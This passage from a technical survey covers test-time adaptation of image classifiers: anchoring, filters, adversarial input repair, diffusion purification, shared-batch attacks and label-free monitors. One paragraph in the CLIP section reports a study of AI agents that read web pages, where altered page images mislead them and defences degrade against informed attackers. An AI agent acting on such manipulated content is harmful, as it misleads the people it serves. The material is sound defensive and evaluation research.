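$$\theta_t = \lambda_t\,\theta_{\text{source}} + (1-\lambda_t)\,\theta_{t-1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{F_t}{F_t+F_{\min}} .$$

Since $F_t$ is at least $F_{\min}$, the source weights always get at least half of the total. On the medium level of CCC, accuracy was 17.3% without adaptation, 1.4% with Tent, 38.9% with RDumb and 43.7% with ABR. With a frozen model, the same rule could move a learned prompt part of the way back to its starting value, but the results for weights don't guarantee that this would work as well.

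PeTTA constrains adaptation instead of resetting the model. It tracks how far the average features of each predicted class have moved from their source values. As the distance grows, it takes smaller steps and penalises changes to the weights more heavily. It also penalises predictions that depart from those of the original model on the same images. The penalty on predictions reduced error much more than a fixed penalty on the weights. In the 20-visit test on CIFAR-10-C, average error was 42.6% without these safeguards, 42.0% with a fixed penalty on the weights, 25.4% with only the penalty on predictions, and 22.8% with the full method.

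This kind of anchor is easy to add to a frozen model, because running the model without the prompt gives the original prediction. BETA does something similar with its local model. An anchor requires an extra run per image, and it pulls predictions towards the original model's mistakes. In heavy fog, for example, the original model answers "geyser" 25.5% of the time, and an anchor would tend to preserve those answers.

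FOA's source statistics anchor features instead of predictions, so they don't directly favour the original answers. On clean ImageNet photographs, which needed no adaptation, FOA left accuracy almost unchanged (85.2% to 85.1%). However, this was an easy test because Niu and colleagues computed the statistics from those same photographs.

### Filters and balanced updates

A filter skips inputs that seem likely to cause bad updates. EATA, which adjusts the normalisation layers, skips images whose predictions have high entropy or resemble those of images it has already used. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's version, this left so little to learn from that accuracy differed by an average of only 0.09 points from the accuracy achieved by simply replacing the normalisation statistics.

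Their settings probably explain this. The filter skipped an image if the cosine similarity between its class probabilities and the running average of those of earlier images was above 0.05. If that average is spread evenly over $K$ classes, the similarity is at least $1/\sqrt K$ for any prediction. With ten classes the minimum is 0.32, so the filter would skip every image. With 1,000 classes it is 0.03, so confident predictions could pass. The result shows that a filter can switch adaptation off without anyone noticing, but it is weak evidence about how a well-tuned filter would perform.

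A memory that holds equal numbers of images from each class can protect against long runs of one class. But without labels, the method has to use its own predictions to sort the images into classes. RoTTA uses this kind of memory and still collapsed.

Nielen and colleagues keep every image but divide each one's entropy by the estimated frequency of its predicted class, so 900 "normal" predictions have no more total weight than 100 "tumour" predictions. On the tissue slides, this raised the ResNet-50's average balanced accuracy to 96.5%, and adaptation did not collapse for any pair of hospitals.

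Reweighting has a drawback when a class is common in the predictions because it really is common. If only a few slides in a batch show tumours, the "tumour" predictions may be mostly false alarms, and the reweighting gives them half the influence. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that their frequency estimate can get worse under label shift. On ImageNet-C, a vision transformer using their method's default setting reached 64.4% accuracy with shuffled classes but 42.2% under heavy label shift, where the unadapted model scored 39.8% and Tent 53.0%. A slower running average of the class frequencies raised accuracy under label shift to 56.2%.

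## Attackers and input repair

An attacker can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gives the wrong answer. Many methods for repairing such images change the input and leave the classifier frozen, as the corrections for fog and noise do. Attacks are harder to correct than fog or noise, because the attacker chooses the change to exploit the model and may also know how the repair works.

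We can calculate how much this choice matters for a linear classifier. Suppose an image consists of $d$ numbers, each with a weight of $+a$ or $-a$, and no number may change by more than $\epsilon$. If every number changes by $\epsilon$ with a random sign, most of the changes cancel, and the logit typically moves by about $\epsilon a\sqrt d$. An attacker chooses the signs so that every change pushes the logit in the same direction, which moves it by $\epsilon a d$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the attacker's change moves the logit about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as far as a random one.

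Robust accuracy is the share of images that a system still classifies correctly after an attacker alters each one within a fixed limit. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the full range of each colour value.

### Two ways to repair an attacked image

The "reversal vectors" that inspired the convolutional visual prompt come from Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*. They noticed that changes designed to fool a classifier also raise the contrastive loss, although the attacker never aims at it. Their repair adds a pattern $r$ to the attacked image $x_a$ to bring that loss back down:

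$$r = \arg\min_{\|r\|\le\epsilon_v} L_s(x_a + r).$$

Here $L_s$ is the contrastive loss and $\epsilon_v$ is twice the attacker's limit. The search takes 40 gradient steps. Mao and colleagues applied this repair to classifiers already trained on attacked images (adversarial training). The repair raised one classifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.2% to 67.8% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and from 60.9% to 63.8% under the attack that the repair handled worst.

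They also considered an attacker who knows about the repair and tries to fool the classifier while keeping the contrastive loss low, so that there is nothing for the repair to fix. In their tests this cancelled the benefit of the repair, but it also weakened the attack on the classifier so much that the attacker did better by ignoring the repair.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed something simpler. Attacks lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer, so their "anti-adversary" layer changes the input to raise confidence in whatever answer the classifier currently gives:

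$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\zeta}\, L\bigl(f(x+\zeta),\,\hat y(x)\bigr), \qquad g(x) = f(x+\gamma).$$

$L$ is the classification loss and $\hat y(x)$ is the classifier's own prediction, so the layer minimizes the pseudo-label loss, using two gradient steps. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the layer raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.5% to 79.2%. It also raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7% against an attacker who could only query the classifier's output probabilities, without reducing accuracy on clean images.

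However, the layer strengthens the classifier's current answer whether it is right or wrong, as entropy descent does for a single input to a linear classifier. If an attacker has already changed the answer from "cat" to "dog", the layer makes the classifier more certain of "dog". Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any change to an input that fools the classifier alone also fools it with the layer in place. By that argument, the classifier's true robust accuracy with the layer can't be higher than the 60.5% they measured without it.

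### Nine defences tested again

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested both methods and seven others on CIFAR-10. Seven of the nine repair the input, and the other two change the network's internal features. Croce and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the classifier, any extra networks and the defence itself, but not the random numbers it will draw.

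| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier without it | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive repair (Mao and colleagues) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-adversary layer (Alfarra and colleagues) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hedge Defense: raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| AID-purifier: makes an attack detector less suspicious | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
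| SODEF: stabilises the features | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| ATLD+: one repair step guided by a detector | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| ADP: removes noise with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| SOAP: makes predictions for altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Closed-loop control: corrects the features | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

The last row uses a smaller limit of 2/255, and Croce and colleagues obtained its "reported" figure by repeating the developers' own test.

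The first five defences were applied to adversarially trained classifiers, and none of them improved robust accuracy. The contrastive repair's one-point drop is too small to be strong evidence of harm, but its reported gain disappeared. The other four defences improved the robust accuracy of classifiers that had little or no robustness of their own. ADP had the largest gain, 33.7 points, but its robust accuracy was still well below that of adversarial training, which adds no computation at prediction time.

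The 79.2% accuracy reported for the anti-adversary layer came from attacks that follow changes in the classifier's confidence. The layer pushes confidence close to 100% almost everywhere, which leaves those attacks little to follow but doesn't move the boundary between classes. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that looks only at the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the layer. An attack prepared on the classifier alone lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

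### Why weak tests give high scores

A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe, because a better attack might have found a harmful change within the same limit. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make even a poor defence look robust.

Several of the original tests used attacks designed against the unrepaired classifier, then passed the altered images through the repair. This measures robustness against an attacker who doesn't know the repair exists. When Croce and colleagues did this with the contrastive repair, accuracy was 63.9%, close to the published figure. It fell to 58.4% when they designed the attack to account for the repair.

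A default in the AutoAttack software made some results look even better. When AutoAttack fails to fool a classifier, it returns the original image. The adversarially trained classifiers resisted most attacks, so most of the "attacked" images passed to the repair step were clean. This probably explains why Mao and colleagues saw their largest gains under AutoAttack, supposedly the strongest attack they used.

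Even when researchers include the repair in a test, they can fail to attack it properly. Gradients may vanish over dozens of repair steps, and random steps make them noisy. Researchers can also try fewer attacks when a defence takes hundreds of times longer to run.

An attacker who knows about the repair can always ignore that knowledge, so knowing more should never make the best attack weaker. When it seems to, as in the tests by Mao and colleagues, the attacks tested probably didn't use the knowledge well.

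Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing, but they say the findings don't challenge the whole idea of adaptive defences, which they still consider a promising area of research. They want researchers to weigh any gain against the extra computation. They also suggest that this computation could become an advantage if each extra step for the defender forced the attacker to take more than one.

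### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, which lowered accuracy on natural corruptions, was designed to defend against attacks by adding noise to mask the attacker's small change. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% in the original evaluation, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.83%.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) explain in *DiffBreak* why purification protects classifiers less than researchers had hoped. The diffusion model is also a neural network, so an attacker can choose a change that steers the denoising process towards an image the classifier will get wrong. Kassis et al. also found errors in how earlier tests computed gradients through that process.

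Their other objection concerns chance. Purification draws new noise each time, so the same attacked image may fail once and succeed on the next try. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If an attack has probability $p=0.2$ of succeeding on each purification, testing each image once gives 80% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times succeeds 89% of the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also found that testing a single purification underestimates this risk. When Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and counted repeated tries, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

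They propose purifying several copies of the input and taking a majority vote. In the example, a vote over 11 copies would be wrong only about 1% of the time, and an attacker who submitted the input ten times would succeed at least once about 11% of the time. But if the attacker can raise $p$ to 0.6, the vote is wrong 75% of the time, more often than a single purification. In their experiments, voting gave partial protection against attacks that stayed within the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. It failed against smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, which brought robust accuracy close to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Those changes must leave the image looking similar to the original but can exceed the usual pixel limit, so the result isn't directly comparable with the figures for the nine defences.

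Other studies suggest that purification removes less of the attack than its name implies. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the protection to randomness, which makes it hard for an attacker to find an effective direction. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purification rarely restores the original input and mostly smooths the attacker's change.

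Testing has improved since then. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that several studies found AutoAttack too lenient on diffusion defences, and that recent evaluations compute gradients through the whole process. *TARO* (2026) tested purifiers against the smooth changes from *DiffBreak*. Two standard purifiers, including a version of DiffPure, scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while the paper's own method did substantially better. Given the field's history, there is good reason to wait until someone other than the developers has attacked the method before relying on that result.

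### Defences for CLIP

CLIP is easy to fool, and its weights are public. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that CLIP's features for an attacked image change unusually little when they add a small amount of random noise, a property they call false stability. If the change is below a threshold, their defence alters the image by at most 4/255 to push its features as far as possible from their current position. The anti-adversary layer does nearly the opposite, since it reinforces the model's current answer.

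With an attack limit of 1/255, average robust accuracy on 16 datasets was 2.7% for plain CLIP, 12.0% with a version of the anti-adversary layer and 39.2% with the counterattack. The counterattack reduced average accuracy on clean images only from 61.5% to 59.8%, but on ImageNet it reduced accuracy from 59.7% to 49.4%. Under a stronger attack, with a limit of 4/255, average robust accuracy with the counterattack was 20.6%.

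The anti-adversary layer's gain here is probably a side effect of disturbing the attacker's pattern. An exact version of the layer would preserve every wrong answer, but this one takes fairly large steps, which can change the answer.

These results assume that the attacker knows CLIP's weights but not the defence. Xing and colleagues outline an attack that accounts for the counterattack and say it may break the defence, but their main results don't include this attack. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls the same assumption standard for CLIP defences and argues that it is realistic, because attackers can download the model but may not know what a particular user has added. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports an average gain of 52.4 points in robust accuracy under the same assumption.

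The published rankings also disagree. On CIFAR-10, Xing and colleagues measured 28.8% for their counterattack and 12.4% for the anti-adversary layer. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reverses the order, with 18.4% for the counterattack and 78.5% for the anti-adversary layer. It also reports 82.1% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on ImageNet for R-TPT, a version of TPT designed to resist attacks. But *ATAC* (2025) reports beating both R-TPT and the counterattack by nearly 50% on average. Differences in the CLIP model and the attack settings could explain much of this disagreement, so a single table is weak evidence about which defence is best.

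Input repair can be much less effective when the attacker knows about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies AI agents that read web pages, where whoever supplies a page's content could alter it to mislead them. Compressing the page image as a JPEG gave 40.0% robust accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about the compression, and 8.3% against one who did. Adding random noise gave 39.6% and 12.1% respectively. The test used only 60 pages, but both drops are large. A company that applies the same defence to every customer may find it hard to keep secret.

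### Attacks on other people's inputs

In all the attacks described so far, the model gets the altered image wrong. When inputs share an adaptation, malicious inputs can also change the model's answers for unaltered images.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested six methods on batches of 200 images. One method replaces the normalisation statistics with those of the batch, and the other five, including Tent, also update weights. On ImageNet-C at medium severity, an attacker who controlled ten images per batch could make the model give a chosen victim image a chosen wrong label in at least 92.8% of trials for every method. With five malicious images, the success rate was between 58% and 81%.

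An attacker can also try to lower accuracy for everyone. With 20 malicious images in the batch, the error on the remaining images rose from 47.8% to 79.0% when the method only replaced the statistics, and from 45.5% to 75.0% with Tent. Most of the danger comes from the statistics, because every image in the batch contributes to the averages the network uses to process the others.

Wu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker who knows the model's weights and can see the other images in the batch, which an ordinary customer of a web service couldn't do. They also found that blending the batch statistics with those from training, and using only the training statistics in the last few layers, roughly halved the success rate of 20 malicious images against an ordinary model, with almost no loss of accuracy. They warn that an attack with more malicious images could still succeed. *On the Adversarial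 Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies a related setting, in which malicious and ordinary users query the same online model and the attack's success depends on errors for the ordinary users.

Freezing the weights doesn't remove this risk if inputs still share something else:

| What the inputs share | Examples |
|---|---|
| Averages over a batch | Recentring |
| A learned prompt or pattern | Convolutional visual prompt, FOA, FOZO, BETA |
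| A memory of earlier images | VPTTA, TDA, GATE |
| Notes from earlier tasks | Dynamic Cheatsheet, ACE |

Methods that start afresh for each input, such as TPT, ZERO and DDA, are not exposed in this way, so Wu and colleagues left single-image methods out of their study. The published code for the repair by Mao and colleagues takes the comparison images for the contrastive loss from the same batch, although the repair looks like a single-image method. Croce and colleagues therefore let the attacker alter the whole batch. Even when they hid the comparison images from the attacker, the repair gave no improvement over the unrepaired classifier.

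Wu and colleagues didn't attack any of the methods in the table, and the risk to learned prompts and image caches appears to be untested. The closest evidence is their result for replacing the normalisation statistics, which changes no learned weights. That result may overstate the danger to simpler corrections, because pixel values have fixed limits and features inside a network don't. For example, turning 5% of the images in a batch from mid-grey to white raises the average brightness by only 2.5% of the full range. For notes, the closest test gave ACE harmful advice, but the experimenters did this by corrupting the model that draws the lessons, not the incoming tasks.

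A service could limit the risk by keeping a separate prompt, cache or set of notes for each customer. An attacker could then harm only their own results, but the method would have fewer inputs to learn from for each customer.

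## Judging without labels whether to adapt

Almost every adaptation method lowers accuracy on some data, so a deployer has to decide when to use it. Without labels, the deployer must rely on indirect evidence, such as the model's confidence or the statistics of the images. Jhawar and Wang, whose Gaussian model shows when recentring helps, also studied whether such evidence can be enough to make this decision.

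### Two situations with the same evidence

Suppose two situations produce the same distribution of unlabelled evidence, but adapting is best in one and keeping the original model is best in the other. Jhawar and Wang prove that if both situations are equally likely, any selection rule picks the wrong action at least half the time on average. A rule can depend only on the evidence, so it chooses to adapt with the same probability $q$ in both situations. It is therefore right with probability $q$ in one and at most $1-q$ in the other, which averages to at most one half. A more powerful selector can't improve on this, and neither can more unlabelled data if the two situations still look the same.

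Their example has three kinds of input, which occur with the same frequencies in both situations:

| Input | Frequency | Original answer | Adapted answer | Truly positive in A | Truly positive in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Positive | Negative | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | Negative | Positive | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 30% | Negative | Negative | 18.75% | 6.25% |

In situation A, the original model is wrong on 75% of the first kind of input, 67.5% of the second and 18.75% of the third. Its error rate is

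$$0.45\times0.75+0.25\times0.675+0.30\times0.1875=56.25\%.$$

The same calculation gives 25% error for the adapted model. In situation B, the original model has 21% error and the adapted model has 52.75%. Someone who knew the situation could choose the better model each time and average 23% error. Always keeping the original model averages 38.6% error, always adapting averages 38.9%, and any rule that uses only the inputs has an average error between those two figures.

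Real situations rarely look exactly alike, so Jhawar and Wang also give an approximate version. If $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions of evidence (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), then

$$P(\text{wrong action}) \ge \frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

At a distance of 0.2, for example, every rule errs at least 40% of the time.

By the same reasoning, an action is safe if it is best in every situation that could have produced the evidence. For example, if a batch could come from light or heavy fog and a correction helps in both, the deployer can apply it without knowing how heavy the fog was or how accurate the model will be.

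### Assumptions that restore an answer

In the example, the same input has different labels in the two situations. Assuming covariate shift would help if the training data contained all three kinds of input, because the owner could then look up how often each was positive. But the assumption doesn't help with inputs that never appeared in training, as is usually the case with foggy photographs.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied this problem for algorithms that learn from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They proved that covariate shift isn't enough to guarantee success when combined with only one of two other assumptions: that the input distributions are similar, or that one classifier does well on both source and target.

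An upper bound that Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, attributes to related work shows what a guarantee can look like. For a classifier $\hat h$ learned from $n$ source examples, it says that with high probability

$$R_t(\hat h) \le \min_h R_t(h) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}} + 2\,\mathbb E_s|f_s-f_t| + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(P_s,P_t).$$

$R_t$ is the error on the target, $V$ measures how flexible the set of classifiers is, $C$ is a constant, and $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the source and target labelling rules. Under covariate shift the third term disappears, but the fourth remains. Foggy and clear photographs hardly overlap as pixel patterns, so their total variation distance is close to 1. The bound then allows an error rate of 100%, although a real classifier may do much better.

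Under suitable assumptions, unlabelled target data can still reduce the number of labelled source examples a learner needs, as Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. They also show that even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in general, identifying a model's accuracy on the target distribution is as hard as identifying the best predictor for that distribution. Every label-free estimate of accuracy therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, whether or not that assumption is stated.

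### The same images in a different order

The order in which images arrive is useful evidence for deciding whether to adapt, but it is easy to overlook. Jhawar and Wang tested this by arranging the same images in two ways, once shuffled and once with images of the same class close together. Average confidence, average entropy and any other summary that ignores order are the same for both arrangements, but online methods such as Tent can behave differently on them.

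The five actions compared were keeping the original model, replacing its normalisation statistics, and changing its weights with Tent, DeYO or ROID. Reordering changed the best action in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 pairs on DomainNet-126, which has photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches of 126 kinds of object.

Jhawar and Wang then trained selectors to predict the best action from the original model's outputs. They used labelled experiments on some shifts for training and tested the selectors on others. On CIFAR-100-C, always keeping the original model gave an error rate 4.98 points above that of the best action. A selector given detailed summaries of the outputs, but not their order, reduced this gap to 1.25 points. One that was also given how the outputs changed over time reduced it to 0.31.

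On DomainNet-126, the selector without order information did no better than always keeping the original model, with a gap of 1.93 points. Giving it eleven numbers that describe how confidence and predicted classes varied over the stream reduced the gap to 0.03 points. The decision was easy once order was available, because the original model was best on every grouped stream and ROID was best on most shuffled ones.

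The advantage of recording order disappeared when Jhawar and Wang generated deployments at random instead of building matched pairs. MORPHEUS, a selector that ignores order, then had a gap of 0.21 points, compared with 0.34 for the selector that recorded it. Order information helps only if order often changes which action is best. A deployer choosing among episodic methods such as DDA and ZERO can ignore order.

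Batch size can also change the decision. In a subset of the CIFAR-100-C tests, reducing the batch size from 200 images to 20 changed the best action half the time.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence and agreement

Garg and colleagues' estimator uses a confidence threshold learned from labelled source images. If the model is 80% accurate on those images, they set the threshold so that the model's confidence exceeds it on 80% of them. If its confidence then exceeds the threshold on only 60% of target images, the estimated accuracy is 60%. Across several kinds of shift, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier estimators. But it assumes that confidence relates to accuracy in roughly the same way on target images as on source images, which is doubtful after entropy minimization.

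Other estimators compare predictions from different models. Across many models, accuracy on source data often has a nearly linear relationship with accuracy on the shifted target data. The rate at which pairs of models agree on source data often has a similar relationship with their agreement rate on target data. When the two lines match, one can fit the line to the agreement rates, which need no target labels, and use it to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that adaptation strengthens both relationships. The approach still needs several models, labelled source data and a shift for which the lines match.

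*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) runs a single model ten times with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's internal signals, and counts how often the answer differs from its answer without dropout. The method assumes that the runs behave like independently trained models, and that the share of runs giving an answer equals the probability that the answer is right.

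Under these assumptions, the disagreement rate equals the error rate. Suppose that for a group of images, 70% of runs predict "cat" and 30% predict "dog", and that 70% of the images show cats and the rest show dogs. Two runs disagree with probability $2\times0.7\times0.3=42\%$. A single run is wrong with the same probability, because in 21% of cases it predicts "dog" for an image of a cat, and in another 21% it predicts "cat" for an image of a dog.

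This fails when the model collapses. If every run says "geyser" for every image, there is no disagreement and the estimated error is zero. AETTA therefore increases the estimate when the predictions in a batch lack variety:

$$\text{estimated error} = \left(\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log K}\right)^{-3} \times \text{disagreement rate},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch and the dropout runs, and $K$ is the number of classes. The correction assumes that a healthy model predicts varied classes. If a batch really contains only 10 of 100 classes, in equal numbers, a confident and accurate model has $H(\bar p)$ at half its maximum. The formula then multiplies the disagreement rate by eight, so 5% disagreement becomes 40% estimated error.

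Lee and colleagues tested AETTA with six adaptation methods on a ResNet-18, which went through the 15 corruptions one after another at the highest severity. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy:

| Estimate | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 15.3 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| Accuracy on labelled source images | 14.0 | 22.3 | 26.2 |
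| Agreement with the model before its last update | 23.9 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| AETTA | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 |

AETTA clearly gave the best estimates, and it detected most collapses. With Tent on CIFAR-100-C, its estimate was 6 points from the true accuracy, while average confidence was 58 points off. But an error of 6 to 9 points is larger than the gain from many input corrections. For example, the convolutional visual prompt reduced error on ImageNet-R by 0.7 points. Estimates for the original and adapted models might share some of their error, which would make the estimated difference between them more accurate, but these tests didn't measure that.

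Lee and colleagues also used AETTA to decide when to reset a model. They reset it if the last five estimates are lower than the five before, or if estimated accuracy falls below a fixed limit such as 20%. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across the six methods, compared with 8.7 points for resetting whenever the corruption changed. Almost all of the gain came from Tent and EATA, which had been failing. For three of the other four methods, the resets lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

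### Choosing settings without labels

A deployer who has decided to adapt must still choose a step size and other settings. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tried several ways to choose them without target labels. On ImageNet-C, where the unadapted ResNet-50 had 18.0% accuracy, the chosen settings gave these results:

| Method | Lowest entropy | Most consistent predictions | Best accuracy on source images | Best on 100 labelled target images | Best possible choice |
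|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.5% | 29.8% | 28.0% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| EATA | 2.0% | 23.4% | 28.9% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| AdaContrast | 33.3% | 3.9% | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| MEMO | 22.6% | 24.4% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

Choosing settings by entropy ruined Tent and EATA, which minimize entropy. The settings with the lowest entropy were those under which the models had collapsed. Choosing by consistency across altered copies of an input also ruined AdaContrast, whose training loss rewards consistency. A check is more useful if it measures something the method hasn't already optimized.

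Cygert and colleagues found that consistency worked fairly well for choosing settings for methods that minimize entropy, and that a measure of how tightly the features cluster worked fairly well for methods that optimize consistency. Neither pairing was reliable on longer streams. The clustering measure picked the best settings for AdaContrast on the shorter ImageNet-R stream, but the settings it picked when the dataset was repeated ten times gave 7.4% accuracy. Settings tuned with labels on another dataset also did poorly, giving Tent 28.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C repeated ten times, compared with 60.4% for the best settings.

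MEMO worked reasonably well under every rule, probably because it is episodic. Episodic input corrections may share this advantage, though Cygert and colleagues tested mainly methods that change weights.

In most cases, 100 randomly chosen target labels were enough to find settings within one point of the best. At 60% accuracy, an estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of about 5 points, so it can't reliably distinguish settings that are one point apart. But 100 labels are easily enough to rule out settings that have caused a collapse, and choosing wrongly between two nearly equal settings does little harm.

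### Alarms that run during use

A setting that works on the first day may fail later, so a deployer also needs a check that runs continuously. Repeating an ordinary statistical test causes too many false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent tests have a 99% chance of producing at least one. Sequential tests limit the chance of even one false alarm over the whole stream.

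Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use such a test to compare the model's average error since deployment with its error on source data. The alarm goes off when a statistical lower bound on the first exceeds an upper bound on the second by more than a chosen tolerance, for example five points. With labels, this needs few assumptions. Without them, the monitor flags every prediction whose uncertainty $u=1-\max_k p_k$ is above a threshold $\lambda$. The error rate is

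$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(u>\lambda) - P(u>\lambda,\ \text{right}) + P(u\le\lambda,\ \text{wrong}).$$

The first term needs no labels. The monitor replaces the second with its value on labelled source data and drops the third. If it flags 35% of target predictions, and 8% of source predictions were flagged but right, its lower bound on target error is 35% − 8% = 27%. The bound holds if, averaged over the stream, the share of target predictions that are flagged but right is at most 8% plus the share that are wrong but not flagged. Checking this requires target labels.

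Schirmer and colleagues limited the monitor's chance of a false alarm to 20% per stream. On ImageNet-C with the heaviest Gaussian noise, the alarm went off within 25 batches for every adaptation method they tested, and it did not go off on clean images. The monitor also detected a collapse they caused by running Tent with a very large step size, even though a collapsed model is usually confident. It can do this because it chooses a new threshold after each update by running the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source images. If the model gets nearly all of those wrong, the new threshold will flag nearly everything.

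In heavy noise, the assumption failed throughout the stream for the unadapted model, because the monitor changes the threshold only when the model changes. With a learned prompt, a deployer could choose a new threshold by running the model on the source images with the current prompt, but Schirmer and colleagues didn't test this. For methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty was a poor signal, and distance to the nearest class centre worked better.

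The alarm can also be slow after a long good period. Suppose error has been 20% for 900 batches and suddenly rises to 100%. The average error takes another 60 batches to reach 25%, before allowing for statistical uncertainty. An alarm also doesn't mean adaptation has done harm. In heavy noise, the adapted model may be much better than the original and still be far worse than it was on clean data.

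Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, monitor prediction entropy with a betting game. They convert each entropy value into its rank $u_j$ among source values, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the ranks are unusually high or low:

$$S_j = S_{j-1}\bigl(1+\epsilon_j(u_j-0.5)\bigr).$$

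The bet $\epsilon_j$ can depend only on earlier images. If the entropies still follow the source distribution, $u_j$ averages 0.5 and the game is fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. If every image instead had rank 0.7 and the bet stayed at 1, the money would grow by a factor of 1.2 with each image and pass 20 units after 17 images.

Bar and colleagues also use the bets to adapt the model. Their method moves the entropies back towards the source distribution instead of minimizing them, so it changes the model little when the data haven't shifted. In a simple example with two Gaussian classes and no shift, entropy minimization collapsed to a single class, while entropy matching barely moved the decision boundary. But the test detects only changes in entropy. A higher share of difficult images could trigger it even if the model worked as well as ever, and it could miss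 confident mistakes whose entropies match the source distribution.

### A gate built for one correction

A gate can ask a narrower question, such as whether a batch contains enough information for a particular correction. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026), in *Adapting Without Gradients*, built one for CASTER, a method that keeps the network frozen. CASTER stores the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of each class's source features, after reducing them to the directions that best separate the classes. For each target batch, it then finds a transformation that turns the overall source statistics into those of the batch:

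$$A=(C_t+\lambda I)^{1/2}(C_s+\lambda I)^{-1/2},\qquad b=m_t-A\,m_s.$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the overall mean and covariance, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. CASTER moves each class mean to $A\mu_c+b$, transforms the covariances to match, and assigns every image to the class whose moved distribution fits it best. This reverses recentring by moving the class distributions to the data. CASTER works on features and replaces the final classifier, so it isn't input adaptation, but one must still decide when to use it.

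The method assumes that the shift affects all classes alike and that a batch represents them well. ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes, but each batch had only 64 images, so at least 936 classes were missing from each batch. Applying the transformation to every batch lowered accuracy by 21.2 points.

To prevent this, CASTER computes what Khazem and Mohamed Serouis call a certificate. It takes the images that the moved classifier labels confidently, maps their features back to source coordinates, and averages them by predicted class. The certificate is the largest distance between one of these averages and its stored class mean, divided by the smallest distance between any two stored class means. A value near 1 means some class appears to have moved about as far as the distance between the two closest classes. CASTER uses the transformation only if the value is at most 0.8 and the batch has enough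 confident images from enough classes. Otherwise it returns the frozen model's answer.

Over 307 test conditions, always applying the transformation lowered accuracy by 3.35 points on average. With the gate, accuracy rose by 1.69 points. Any limit for the gate from 1.0 to 3.9 gave a gain of 1.85 to 1.92 points, so the exact value mattered little. On ImageNet-C the gate rejected every batch, which prevented the loss but did not improve accuracy. A rule against using the method when classes far outnumber images would have had the same effect there.

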